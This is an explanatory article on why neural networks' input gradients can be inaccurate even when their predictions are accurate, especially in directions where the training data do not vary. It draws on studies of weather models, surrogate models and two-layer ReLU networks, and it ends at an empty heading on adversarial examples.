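# Why neural networks give unreliable gradients outside their training data, and what follows for computations built on them

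## Input gradients and the computations that use them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which engineers set by fitting the function to examples. The input gradient of a network is the derivative of its output with respect to its input, or the rate at which the prediction changes when each input number changes slightly. Many computations in science and engineering use this gradient as well as the prediction. Design software uses it to improve the shape of a wing, and meteorologists use it to trace a forecast back to the measurements that most influenced it. The gradient can be wrong even where the prediction is accurate, and both can be wrong on inputs unlike the training examples.

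### Fitting a function to examples

Suppose an engineer wants to predict the drag on a car body from forty numbers that describe its shape. The engineer collects a few thousand shapes with known drag, from a wind tunnel or a slow simulation, and chooses a network $f(x, w)$, where $x$ is the list of forty numbers and $w$ is the list of weights. Training is the search for weights that bring the predictions close to the known answers. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives a standard criterion for predicting a quantity of this kind, the mean squared error:

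$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i, w)\bigr)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the known drag of the $i$-th shape. The formula compares values at $n$ points and does not include the slope of $f$ between them.

Training uses the weight gradient, which is the derivative of the error with respect to the weights. The training algorithm calculates how the error changes with each weight while the examples stay fixed, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The input gradient describes how the predicted drag changes with the car's shape while the weights stay fixed. It has forty entries, and the engineer might use one of them to estimate how much a slightly lower roof would reduce the predicted drag.

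A network with several outputs has one such list of derivatives for each output. Stacked as the rows of a matrix, the lists form the Jacobian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$, the sensitivity of output $i$ to input $j$. (Textbooks also speak of a weight Jacobian. "Jacobian" alone usually means the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input.)

An input gradient can reflect real physical relationships. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) studied a network that forecasts the weather directly from observations. They froze its weights and computed how the temperature it predicted twelve hours ahead on Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, depended on each satellite reading in the input. Early in training the sensitivities were small. After 50,000 training steps they formed a clear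 pattern, with larger values to the west of the island, which is upwind because the region has strong westerly winds. At least in this case, the network learned a physically sensible gradient without being trained to produce a correct one.

### Automatic differentiation

Nobody derives these gradients by hand. Software does it, by a family of techniques called automatic differentiation, which Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, survey. Any numerical program, however long, is a sequence of elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and sines, and each of these has a known derivative. The chain rule of calculus combines them. Their worked example is the function

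$$y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$$

at the point $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. For the derivative with respect to $x_1$, the logarithm contributes $1/x_1 = 0.5$, the product contributes $x_2 = 5$ and the sine contributes nothing, so the answer is 5.5. A network differs from this example mainly in having millions or billions of operations.

Software usually computes a network's gradients by backpropagation. It runs the network once and stores the intermediate results, then starts from the output and multiplies by the derivative of each operation in reverse order until it reaches the input. This is the standard way to compute the weight gradient, and the same backward pass can also supply the input gradient. Meteorologists call the equivalent procedure for their physical models an adjoint model.

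A cruder alternative is the finite difference, which changes one input, runs the program again, and divides the change in output by the change in input. This needs at least one extra run for every input, and it is inexact, because a large change misses the function's curvature and a tiny one makes rounding error large relative to the change in output. Automatic differentiation doesn't need a separate run for each input, and its answers are correct to the precision of the machine's arithmetic.

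Automatic differentiation gives correct derivatives for the program, but a program usually implements only an approximation to the function its user has in mind. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) points out that two functions with nearly identical values can have completely different derivatives. Its example is a sine function that looks up its answers in a table. Even if the table holds the right value for every number the computer can represent, the function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so automatic differentiation returns zero where the user expects a cosine.

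A trained network approximates some other function, such as the true drag of a car. Automatic differentiation returns the exact slope of the network, so if that slope differs from the slope of the true drag, the error comes from the function that training produced. More careful arithmetic cannot correct it. The engineer has to obtain a different function by changing the data, the training criterion or the network design.

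The one exception is at points where a function has a kink or a program treats a single value as a special case. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) describes a program that computes $x^2$ everywhere but has a separate branch for $x = 1$, where it returns the constant 1. Its values are all correct, but automatic differentiation gives a derivative of 0 at $x = 1$ instead of 2, so a minimization that starts there never moves. Many networks contain kinks because they use the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. But these errors occur at isolated points or on thin boundaries, so they cannot explain a gradient that is wrong across a whole region.

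### Two ways to be out of distribution

The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of inputs from which the training data came. Researchers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike those data. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. A photograph of a house is out of distribution for this network, and so is a dog of a breed missing from the training set. The tutorial classes such inputs as near or far according to their distance from the training data. For gradients, direction matters as well as distance, because a derivative describes the effect of moving the input in a particular direction, and the data may vary a great deal in one direction and not at all in another.

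A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, or one point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Numbers picked at random almost always produce static. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) discusses a well-known set of 698 images of this size, all of the same sculpted face. Researchers believe these images vary in only three ways, two for the position of the camera and one for the lighting. If so, all 698 points lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space. Such a surface is called a data manifold, and a direction that leads away from it is an off-manifold direction.

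The manifold is an idealization. Eight methods of estimating the number of dimensions of the face images gave answers from about 3.5 to nearly 26. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 dimensions, but adds that the manifold description fails when the input variables are independent of one another, and that distant pixels in an image tend toward independence. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the manifold hypothesis controversial for natural images but lists much experimental support for it. For gradients, it matters only that real data vary much less in some directions than in others, a weaker claim that is hard to dispute.

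Suppose all the training points in a two-dimensional input space lie on the left half of a thin curve. One test point lies on the same curve, far to the right. Another lies just above the left half of the curve, very close to several training points. Both are out of distribution. The first is far from every training point, but it can be reached by moving along the curve. The training points vary in that direction, so they at least contain a trend that the network can continue. The second is close to the training points, but reaching it requires moving off the curve. The training points don't vary in that direction, so they contain no information about what the output should be there.

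In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) made both kinds of point from images of handwritten digits. They trained a second network to generate digits from a short list of numbers. The columns of that network's Jacobian give the directions along the manifold, and from these they computed the directions at right angles to it. A step at right angles mostly changed background pixels, which hardly vary in the data. Points on the manifold but near the edge of the data differed in their strokes instead.

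Small steps off the manifold can make a network misclassify an input. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause this error, and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that, on images of letters and digits, they leave the manifold at almost a right angle. An input can also be out of distribution in both ways, far along the curve and off it.

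### Networks inside larger computations

Some systems use a network's output, or its gradient, in a further computation, whereas a network that labels photographs produces the final result itself. There are four common ways to use a network inside a larger computation.

An optimizer can improve a design by following a network's input gradient. A car maker's software, for example, might repeatedly adjust a body's shape in the direction that the network predicts will reduce drag. Savage, Burnett and Price (2026), in *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities*, used this method to design test assemblies of nuclear material that would match a cask for transporting reactor fuel. Such an assembly is useful for checking safety calculations only if it responds to errors in the nuclear data much as the real system does. They trained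 a surrogate, a network that stands in for a slow simulation, on 3,000 layouts, and then followed its input gradient to choose a material for each cell of a 32-by-32 grid. The resulting designs had similarity scores of 0.978, 0.813 and 0.933 for three configurations of the cask, where the usual requirement is 0.9. The cask lay outside the range of the training layouts in several respects, so matching it could lead the optimizer toward designs unlike those in the data.

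A network's output can become part or all of its next input. A chatbot produces text one fragment at a time and adds each fragment to the input for the next. Learned weather models and many learned simulations work the same way, using each predicted state to predict the following one. A sequence produced this way is called a rollout.

Derivatives can also travel back through a whole rollout. A forecaster may want to know, for instance, which small change in Monday's weather would have done most to weaken Friday's storm. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the network at step $t$, the chain rule gives

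$$\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_0} = J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_1$$

so the answer depends on a product of as many Jacobians as there are steps. GraphCast, a weather network that advances six hours per call, needs twenty calls for a five-day forecast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes a calculation that carries the gradient back through every one of GraphCast's six-hour steps, in order to adjust the weather at the start. Some robots plan their movements by the same method, with a world model, a network that predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action.

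Finally, a network's own predictions can serve as its training targets. A backgammon program can improve its estimate of a position by moving it toward its estimate of the position one move later. This method is based on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, usually with a discount. Estimates can satisfy this equation and still be wrong. With a discount of 0.9, a program that overestimates the next position by 10 points and the present one by 9 still satisfies the equation. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that with a finite set of data, infinitely many wrong answers satisfy the equation exactly, so the mismatch between its two sides can shrink to zero without the estimates improving.

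### Test error and what it leaves out

Engineers usually check a network by its test error, which is the error of its predictions on examples held out from training. Test error measures the accuracy of predicted values, one call at a time, on inputs from the training distribution and against independent answers. It therefore doesn't measure how well the network performs in any of the four uses. An optimizer needs accurate gradients at inputs it chooses itself. A rollout also generates its own inputs, and a derivative through it depends on a product of Jacobians that the test never computes. When the network supplies its own targets, a low error against them is not evidence of accuracy.

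A surrogate model can predict a quantity accurately and still have an inaccurate gradient. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, trained surrogates for controlling fluid flow and compared each one's gradient with finite differences from the full flow solver. One surrogate predicted the quantity to be minimized with a correlation of 0.9996, but the correlation for its gradient with respect to the control action was only 0.459.

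Feedback produces equally stark failures. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) replaced one routine in a simulation of a collapsing star with a network. On held-out data, the network accounted for 98% of the variation in one key output, the proportion of electrons in the matter, but the simulation crashed within two steps. The immediate cause was a different output, the change in energy, whose true size was typically thousands of times smaller than the network's error. Test error also did not predict which networks would last longer. Across fourteen networks, its correlation with the number of steps survived was −0.04 after adjusting for a difference between two families of network.

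*Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) shows how an average error can hide the errors that matter for control. The surrogate's dangerous errors arose when the laser turned back sharply over material that was already close to the upper temperature limit. Randomly generated test runs reached that state rarely and briefly, so it barely affected the average error. The controller, by design, held the material there permanently. Two surrogates with fairly similar worst-case test errors, about 80 and 71 degrees, behaved drastically differently once the controller used them. The study concludes that accuracy on recorded runs is necessary but not sufficient for control.

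## Why accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate slopes

A network's slopes can be wrong even on inputs from the training distribution. A low test error means that its predictions are close to the true values, but two curves can be close in value and still have different slopes.

### A small error with a steep slope

Suppose a network's prediction differs from the true function by a fine ripple:

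$$e(x) = 0.01\,\sin(200x)$$

Suppose a network's prediction differs from the true function by $0.01\sin(200x)$. The error never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its derivative is $2\cos(200x)$, which varies between −2 and 2. If the true slope is 0.5, the network's slope ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and has the wrong sign at about 42% of points. An optimizer using the network's slope at one of those points would move the wrong way.

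A ripple of height $A$ and frequency $k$ in a network's output has a slope of up to $Ak$. Test error limits $A$ but not $k$. Training may not remove the ripple either. With $A = 0.01$ and $k = 200$, for example, the ripple crosses zero about every 0.0157. If the training points have the same spacing, they can all fall on these crossings, which makes the training error exactly zero. Test points between them would show an error of at most 0.01, which many engineers would accept.

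Accurate values do limit the error in average slopes over longer distances. The average slope between two points is the change in value divided by the distance $L$ between them. If the network's values are always within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, its average slope is within $2\varepsilon/L$ of the true average slope. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.02 over a distance of 1, but the limit rises to 2 over a distance of 0.01. Automatic differentiation gives the slope at a single point, where $L$ shrinks to zero and accurate values put no limit on the error. If the network has a ripple, a finite difference with a large step can therefore estimate the true slope better than the network's exact derivative does.

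The ripple is an invented example, but networks built from rectified linear units have a slope error that they cannot avoid. With a single input, the graph of such a network is a chain of straight pieces. Suppose each piece has width $h$ and joins two points on a true curve with second derivative $f''$. The largest errors are then

$$\text{value error} = \frac{f''h^2}{8}, \qquad \text{slope error} = \frac{f''h}{2}$$

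For $f(x) = x^2$ the second derivative is 2, so pieces of width 0.1 give a value error of 0.0025 and a slope error of 0.1. The piece from $x = 1$ to $x = 1.1$ has a slope of 2.1 throughout, while the true slope rises from 2 to 2.2. The piece's slope is correct in the middle, where its value is least accurate, and wrong by 0.1 at the two ends, where its value is exact. Halving the width divides the value error by four but the slope error only by two. The network would need forty times as many pieces to bring the slope error down to 0.0025 as well.

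Better training cannot remove this slope error. A straight piece has one slope, but the true slope changes by $f''h$ across it, so the two must differ by at least $f''h/2$ somewhere. Shifting each piece up or down by half its largest value error reduces that error to its minimum, $f''h^2/16$, without changing the slope. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 24 training runs, the largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times this minimum.

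They also trained a network with twelve rectified linear hidden units on samples of $x^2$, over a range where the true slope runs from −6 to 6. Raising the number of samples from 5 to 150 cut the error in the values from 0.399 to 0.052. However, the network's output has at most thirteen straight pieces, so the true slope must change by at least 12/13, or about 0.92, across one of them. Because the network's slope is constant on each piece, it is wrong by at least 0.46 somewhere, however many samples the network receives. A network with smooth units can bend between the samples and avoid this minimum error, though its output can still ripple.

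### How slowly slopes improve with data

Statisticians have known for decades that derivatives are harder to learn than values. In 1982 Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how fast the error can shrink as the number of examples $n$ grows. For a function of $d$ inputs that can be differentiated $p$ times, the best achievable error in its $m$-th derivative shrinks in proportion to $n^{-r}$, where

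$$r = \frac{p - m}{2p + d}$$

Setting $m = 0$ gives the rate for values and $m = 1$ the rate for slopes. No method can guarantee a faster rate for every function of this kind.

With one input and two derivatives, the exponent is 0.4 for values and 0.2 for slopes. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 316 times as much data for values and 100,000 times as much for slopes. The gap is narrower for smoother functions. With ten derivatives, the same reduction takes about 126 times as much data for values and 215 times as much for slopes.

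These are worst-case rates, and in high dimensions they imply implausibly large data requirements. For a function of the forty numbers that describe a car body, with two derivatives, predicting values alone ten times more accurately would require $10^{22}$ times as much data. Networks evidently learn such functions from far less, presumably because real functions have more structure than the theorem assumes. The rates also describe the best possible method, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only to match values to reach the best rate for slopes.

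### When a small error does guarantee an accurate slope

The ripple has a steep slope because it curves sharply, with a second derivative that reaches 400. If the error curves only gently, a small prediction error implies a small slope error.

Let $e$ be the difference between the network and the true function. Suppose $e$ always lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and its second derivative never exceeds $K$ in size. If $e$ has slope $s$ at some point, that slope needs a distance of at least $s/K$ to fall to zero. Over that distance $e$ rises by at least $s^2/2K$. The same holds on the other side of the point, so $e$ changes by at least $s^2/K$ in total. It has only $2\varepsilon$ of room, which gives

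$$s \le \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon K}$$

This is the simplest case of the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality, which relates the sizes of a function's successive derivatives. With an error of 0.01 and a second derivative of at most 2, the slope error cannot exceed 0.2. For the ripple, with $K = 400$, the limit is 2.8 and the actual slope error is 2. At the edge of the range, only one side is available, so the limit is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon K}$, about 40% larger.

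If a network's values are accurate and its error is smooth, its slopes are accurate too. But the usual training loss doesn't penalize curvature, and test error doesn't measure it. Two networks with the same test error can therefore differ greatly in smoothness and in the quality of their gradients. Some training methods do penalize roughness, or train on known derivatives as well as values. Inferring accurate slopes from accurate values also assumes that the error stays small on both sides of the point, along the direction in which the slope is measured. In a high-dimensional space, the data may not extend in that direction at all.

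### A test against exact sensitivities

The mathematics shows only that slopes can be wrong. Measuring how wrong they are in trained networks requires the true slopes for comparison. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, obtained them for Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the flow in a fluid layer heated from below and cooled from above. They generated the training data with a two-dimensional simulation of the fluid, and used an adjoint of the same simulation to compute its derivatives, which served as the reference gradients.

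Four networks were trained on 50 simulated runs and tested on 20 more. All four used the same data, training criterion and optimizer, and each predicted the fluid's temperature and velocity a short time step ahead. Two, FNO and AFNO, combine information across the fluid by treating its state as a sum of waves. The other two use attention, which weights parts of the input by their relevance to one another. Swin Transformer applies attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer, and IFactFormer-RB applies it along one axis at a time.

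All four networks forecast well. Over rollouts of 100 steps, the average error stayed below about 12% of the size of the true state for all of them, and below 6% for IFactFormer-RB. The one sign of a problem was in the Nusselt number, which measures how much heat the fluid carries. Swin Transformer predicted the full state better than AFNO, but its error in the Nusselt number eventually became larger than AFNO's.

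Chen and colleagues then examined how the average temperature in a small target region, twenty steps ahead, depended on the earlier state of the whole fluid. In the example they illustrate, the adjoint traced this dependence upstream. At early times, the sensitivity formed a long band some way from the target, along the edge of a structure that later drifted into the target. IFactFormer-RB reproduced the band. Swin Transformer broke the band into patches of opposite sign, exaggerated the sensitivity close to the target and showed little along the rest of the path.

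They scored the gradients by relative error and cosine similarity. Relative error is the size of the difference between the network's gradient and the true one, divided by the size of the true one. Cosine similarity compares only their directions, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The approximate averages over the test runs were as follows.

| Network | Rank in forecast accuracy | Relative error of gradient | Cosine similarity |
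|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

A gradient of zero everywhere would have a relative error of exactly 1, so by this measure three of the four networks did worse than no gradient at all. A cosine similarity of 0.3 means that a small step along the network's gradient changes the target temperature by only 30% as much as an equal step along the true gradient. Forecast accuracy was not irrelevant, since the most accurate network also had the best gradients. But the second most accurate network had gradients no better than those of the least accurate. The pattern was the same for other target regions and for longer forecasts. (These gradients run back through as many as twenty calls to the network, so they depend on products of Jacobians, in which errors can compound.)

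The networks also respond incorrectly to changes of realistic size, not just to the infinitesimal changes that a gradient describes. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding disturbances of various sizes to the starting state and running both the simulation and the networks. The adjoint predicted the simulation's response well for all but the largest disturbances, and each network's gradient likewise predicted that network's own response. But the networks' responses differed from the simulation's by far more than the linear approximation could explain. IFactFormer-RB was again the closest to the simulation and Swin Transformer the furthest from it.

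Given this result, a very fine ripple is unlikely to be the main cause. A ripple much finer than the disturbances would have averaged out, so the network's gradient would have disagreed with its response to the disturbances. Instead, the networks mispredicted how real disturbances develop. They could still forecast accurately because the effect of a disturbance can be smaller than the forecast error. For example, if two forecasts are each wrong by up to 5% and the true outcomes differ by 1%, the predicted difference can be anywhere from −9% to 11%.

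The reason the four networks differed so much is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that wave-based networks may lose localized pathways when they discard some of the waves, and that attention within windows may produce a fragmented Jacobian. They call these hypotheses because the networks also differ in many other ways, including their number of weights.

In a smaller experiment, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026) trained a network on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solutions circle chaotically around two lobes. The network accounted for 99.99% of the variation in the test data, and its gradients could be checked against the true Jacobian, which the equations give at every point. The gradients tended to be least accurate within the lobes, where the forecasts were best, and more accurate in the corridor between the lobes,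 where small disturbances grow quickly and the forecasts were worse.

Higgs and colleagues explain that disturbances grow slowly within a lobe, so a network can forecast well there even if its sensitivities are wrong in any of many ways. Their measure may also account for some of the pattern, because it compares the directions of gradients, and a slope error of a given size changes the direction of a small gradient more than that of a large one. Either way, a user who trusted the gradient most where the forecasts were best would have trusted it in the wrong places.

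### Adjoint tests of weather models

The real atmosphere has no exact adjoint, so meteorologists can only compare a learned model's gradients with those of a conventional physics-based model, which has its own errors. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, made this comparison for GraphCast and for NeuralGCM, a hybrid that uses a conventional solver for large-scale motion and neural networks for processes such as cloud formation. They wanted to know whether the gradients were good enough for data assimilation, the procedure that adjusts a model's starting state to fit recent observations.

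Researchers first confirmed that GraphCast's derivatives were numerically exact. Then they changed the west–east wind at one point in the jet stream and followed the effect for six hours. In both GraphCast and the conventional model MPAS-A, a wave travelled downstream. But GraphCast also kept a strong response at the original point, where MPAS-A showed none.

The backward calculation had similar faults. When Tian and colleagues calculated which earlier conditions influenced the temperature at that point, GraphCast showed no sensitivity to upstream temperatures, whereas MPAS-A showed some. GraphCast was also about ten times as sensitive to humidity as MPAS-A. NeuralGCM produced a more plausible upstream pattern but had noise at various heights, especially in temperature. Tian and colleagues concluded that an assimilation system using GraphCast's gradient might fit a single observation better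 but make the forecast worse elsewhere.

These results come from a few cases on one date. The MPAS-A adjoint, which served as the reference, leaves out convection, radiation and other processes too small for its grid, while GraphCast's gradient includes their effects. Some of the disagreement over humidity could therefore come from physics missing from the adjoint, but this is a less plausible explanation for the response that stayed in place for six hours.

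Other comparisons have been much more favourable. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues found that a learned model's 36-hour sensitivities for the storm Xynthia were very similar in structure to those of a physics-based adjoint. In *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (2026), Doyle and Lloveras report correlations of 0.7 or more between learned and conventional sensitivities in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about two days. Part of the difference may come from the quantity each study traced. Tian and colleagues traced the temperature at a single point, whereas Baño-Medina and colleagues traced the kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay. Averaging over a region may hide fine-scale errors.

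Work on tropical cyclones also suggests that the broad pattern of a gradient can be right. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used the gradients of FuXi, another learned weather model, to search for the small change in starting conditions that would most alter a five-day cyclone forecast. At each step of the search they removed every feature of the gradient smaller than about 200 kilometres. They then put the changes they found into WRF, a physics-based model. For twelve cyclones, these changes grew faster in both models than random changes or typical forecast errors did. For Typhoon Chanthu, the changes moved the predicted track by more than 1,400 kilometres in each model. The experiment shows that FuXi's filtered gradients pointed toward real sensitivities, but not whether these were the strongest ones,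 because Pu and colleagues did not run the same search with WRF's own gradients.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts throughout 2020, and cut the average error at ten days by 86%. This reduction alone doesn't establish that GraphCast's gradients match those of the atmosphere. Adjustments based on GraphCast's exact gradients can reduce its error either by correcting mistakes in the starting conditions or by making up for faults in the model.

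### Checking a gradient without a reference

Many systems have no adjoint of any kind. Chen and colleagues considered one such case using CTEFNet, a network that predicts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It uses twelve months of ocean and atmosphere data to forecast sea surface temperature in the central Pacific for the next two years, with useful skill up to 20 months ahead. They computed the network's gradients for eleven El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and checked them in three ways.

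Leaving out any one event, even the extreme ones of 1982, 1997 and 2015, did not change the average pattern much. The gradients also predicted how CTEFNet's forecast would respond when Chen and colleagues altered the temperatures and winds in three ocean regions. Finally, the pattern agreed with what oceanographers know about El Niño. From about nine months ahead, the forecast depended on warmth in the eastern Pacific, westerly winds that push warm water toward it, and cooling in the tropical North Atlantic.

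The first two checks are weaker than they look. A network can make the same mistake for every event, and an average over eleven events can hide errors in the individual gradients that an optimizer would follow. The test with altered inputs only checks whether a gradient is consistent with the network it came from. Swin Transformer passed an equivalent test in the convection benchmark even though its gradients were typically more than 70 degrees away from the true ones.

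Agreement with known physics is better evidence, though Chen and colleagues call it consistency, not direct validation. Scientists can also check for it only where they already know roughly what the gradient should look like. If CTEFNet's gradients had indicated an unfamiliar influence on El Niño, scientists could not have used this check to determine whether it was a discovery or an error.

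## Directions in which the training data never vary

If the training inputs never vary in some direction, any slope in that direction fits the training data equally well. The network's slope there then depends on something other than the data, often its random initial weights. The problem cannot show up in the test error, because the test inputs don't vary in that direction either.

### What training leaves unchanged

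Suppose a car maker describes each car by its body length $x_1$ and its wheelbase $x_2$, scaled so that the two are equal in every car it has measured. Suppose also that the drag, in suitable units, equals this common value. A model that predicts drag as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ then fits every measured car perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The two inputs are always equal, so the two weights change by the same amount. If they start at the random values 0.9 and −0.3, training adds 0.2 to each and stops at 1.1 and −0.1. The model makes no errors on any car of this kind. It also predicts that a longer wheelbase on the same body would slightly reduce the drag, and this prediction comes entirely from the random start. With starting weights of −0.3 and 0.9, the same data would have produced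 a model that predicts a large increase.

A million more cars with matching lengths would change nothing. A few cars whose wheelbase and body length differ would settle the question.

### A lower bound on the leftover gradient

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple neural network, and calculated how large the leftover slope must be. Their network has one hidden layer:

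$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ input numbers, $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, and $w_i$ is the list of $d$ weights that feed the $i$-th of $m$ hidden units. These weights start as independent random numbers with variance $1/d$, a standard choice. Each output weight $u_i$ stays fixed at $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output $N$. The training inputs all lie in a flat subspace, so they never vary in the $\ell$ directions perpendicular to it.

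The proof begins by rotating the coordinates so that the unused directions become the last $\ell$ entries of the input. This is allowed because the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. After the rotation, every training input ends in $\ell$ zeros.

For each example, gradient descent changes $w_i$ by a multiple of $x$, or not at all if the unit's output is zero. Since $x$ ends in $\ell$ zeros, the last $\ell$ entries of $w_i$ keep their initial values throughout training.

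The input gradient at a point $x_0$ in the data subspace is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active units, those whose input is not negative. In the last $\ell$ coordinates, which the data never use, the weights $w_i$ keep their random starting values, so the gradient there is a weighted sum of those values. Training affects which units are active at $x_0$ only through the other entries of the weights, because $x_0$ is zero in the last $\ell$ coordinates. The starting values in the sum are therefore still independent random numbers.

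It remains to find the size of the sum. If $k$ units are active, each of the $\ell$ entries has variance $k/(md)$, so the squared length of the whole list averages $k\ell/(md)$. A long list of random numbers rarely has less than half its average squared length. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the gradient that points away from the data therefore satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

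For a network with 1,000 inputs, 900 unused directions and half its hidden units active, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.9 / 2}$, or about 0.47, and the typical value is about 0.67. The chance of falling below the bound is less than one in $10^{24}$. The formula does not include the number of training examples or the length of training.

Whether a slope of 0.47 is steep depends on the slopes along the data. If each of the 1,000 input numbers has a magnitude of around 1, two inputs might be about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32, apart. An output that changes by 1 between them has an average slope of about 0.03, so the leftover slope of 0.47 is about fifteen times as steep. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) makes this comparison for inputs of any dimension. With more input numbers, the slope along the data tends to shrink, while the leftover slope stays the same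 if the same fraction of directions is unused.

### Beyond the assumptions of the theorem

The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, trained by plain gradient descent on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace, with the output weights held fixed. Some popular training methods rescale the step for each weight separately, which can move weights out of the data subspace, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Melamed and colleagues also leave curved surfaces as an open problem. On a curved surface, a direction that leads away from the data at one point may run along them at another, so training can change weights that would stay fixed if the data lay in a flat subspace.

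Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs beyond the simplest case. They trained networks with two and five layers, adjusting all the weights, on seven points along a line in a plane. The boundary between the two classes passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line, where nothing in the data required a boundary.

Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction, but often very little. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels, but 86 directions account for 90% of the variation. In CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 input numbers each, 98 directions account for the same share. Training can learn from weak variation, but only slowly. In a linear model fitted to minimize squared error, what remains of the random initial weights in a given direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance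 of the data in that direction. If one direction has a ten-thousandth of the variance of another, the remainder there takes about ten thousand times as many steps to shrink by the same factor, and training normally stops long before then.

### Shrinking the leftover

The leftover gradient consists of starting weights, so it shrinks in proportion to them. Melamed and colleagues show that reducing the variance of the starting weights from $1/d$ to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, keeps the off-manifold gradient around or below $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 1,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.03, similar to the slope along the data.

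L2 regularization has the same effect more gradually. It adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which multiplies each weight by a factor slightly below 1 at every step. Training on the data counteracts this shrinkage in the useful weights, but nothing counteracts it in the unused directions. If each step multiplies a leftover weight by 0.9999, about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

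Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of smaller starting weights by training three-layer networks on two datasets, one confined to a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space and one of digit images reduced to 32 directions. When the first layer's weights started smaller, it took a larger change in the unused directions to make the network misclassify an input, but the change required within the data subspace stayed almost the same.

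Both methods push the slope in the unused directions toward zero. For a classifier this is usually what the user wants, since a step at right angles to all the data brings an image no closer to another class. In a physical problem, the true slope may be far from zero. A car's drag depends on its wheelbase even if the measured cars don't show that effect separately, so a model with zero slope for wheelbase is also wrong. A zero slope at least keeps an optimizer from moving in a random direction.

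Random leftovers also differ from one network to the next. Melamed and Caruana proved that for two networks trained on the same data from different random starts, the cosine similarity of their off-manifold gradients is at most around $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of unused directions. With 900 unused directions, that is about 0.03, so the two gradients are almost at right angles. This difference is useful because slopes that the networks learned from the data should agree much better.

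Melamed and Caruana used this to explain the decisions of a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each input was 500 words of 64 numbers each, or 32,000 numbers, and about 6,000 directions contained nearly all the variation. A common method treats the words with the largest gradients as the most important, but for one hostile review it picked out neutral words. They instead trained several more networks from different starts, set aside the words with very large gradients, and chose those on which the networks agreed, which included phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". The same comparison can flag a suspect gradient where no reference is available, though it can miss an error that all the networks learned from the data.

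### Adversarial examples

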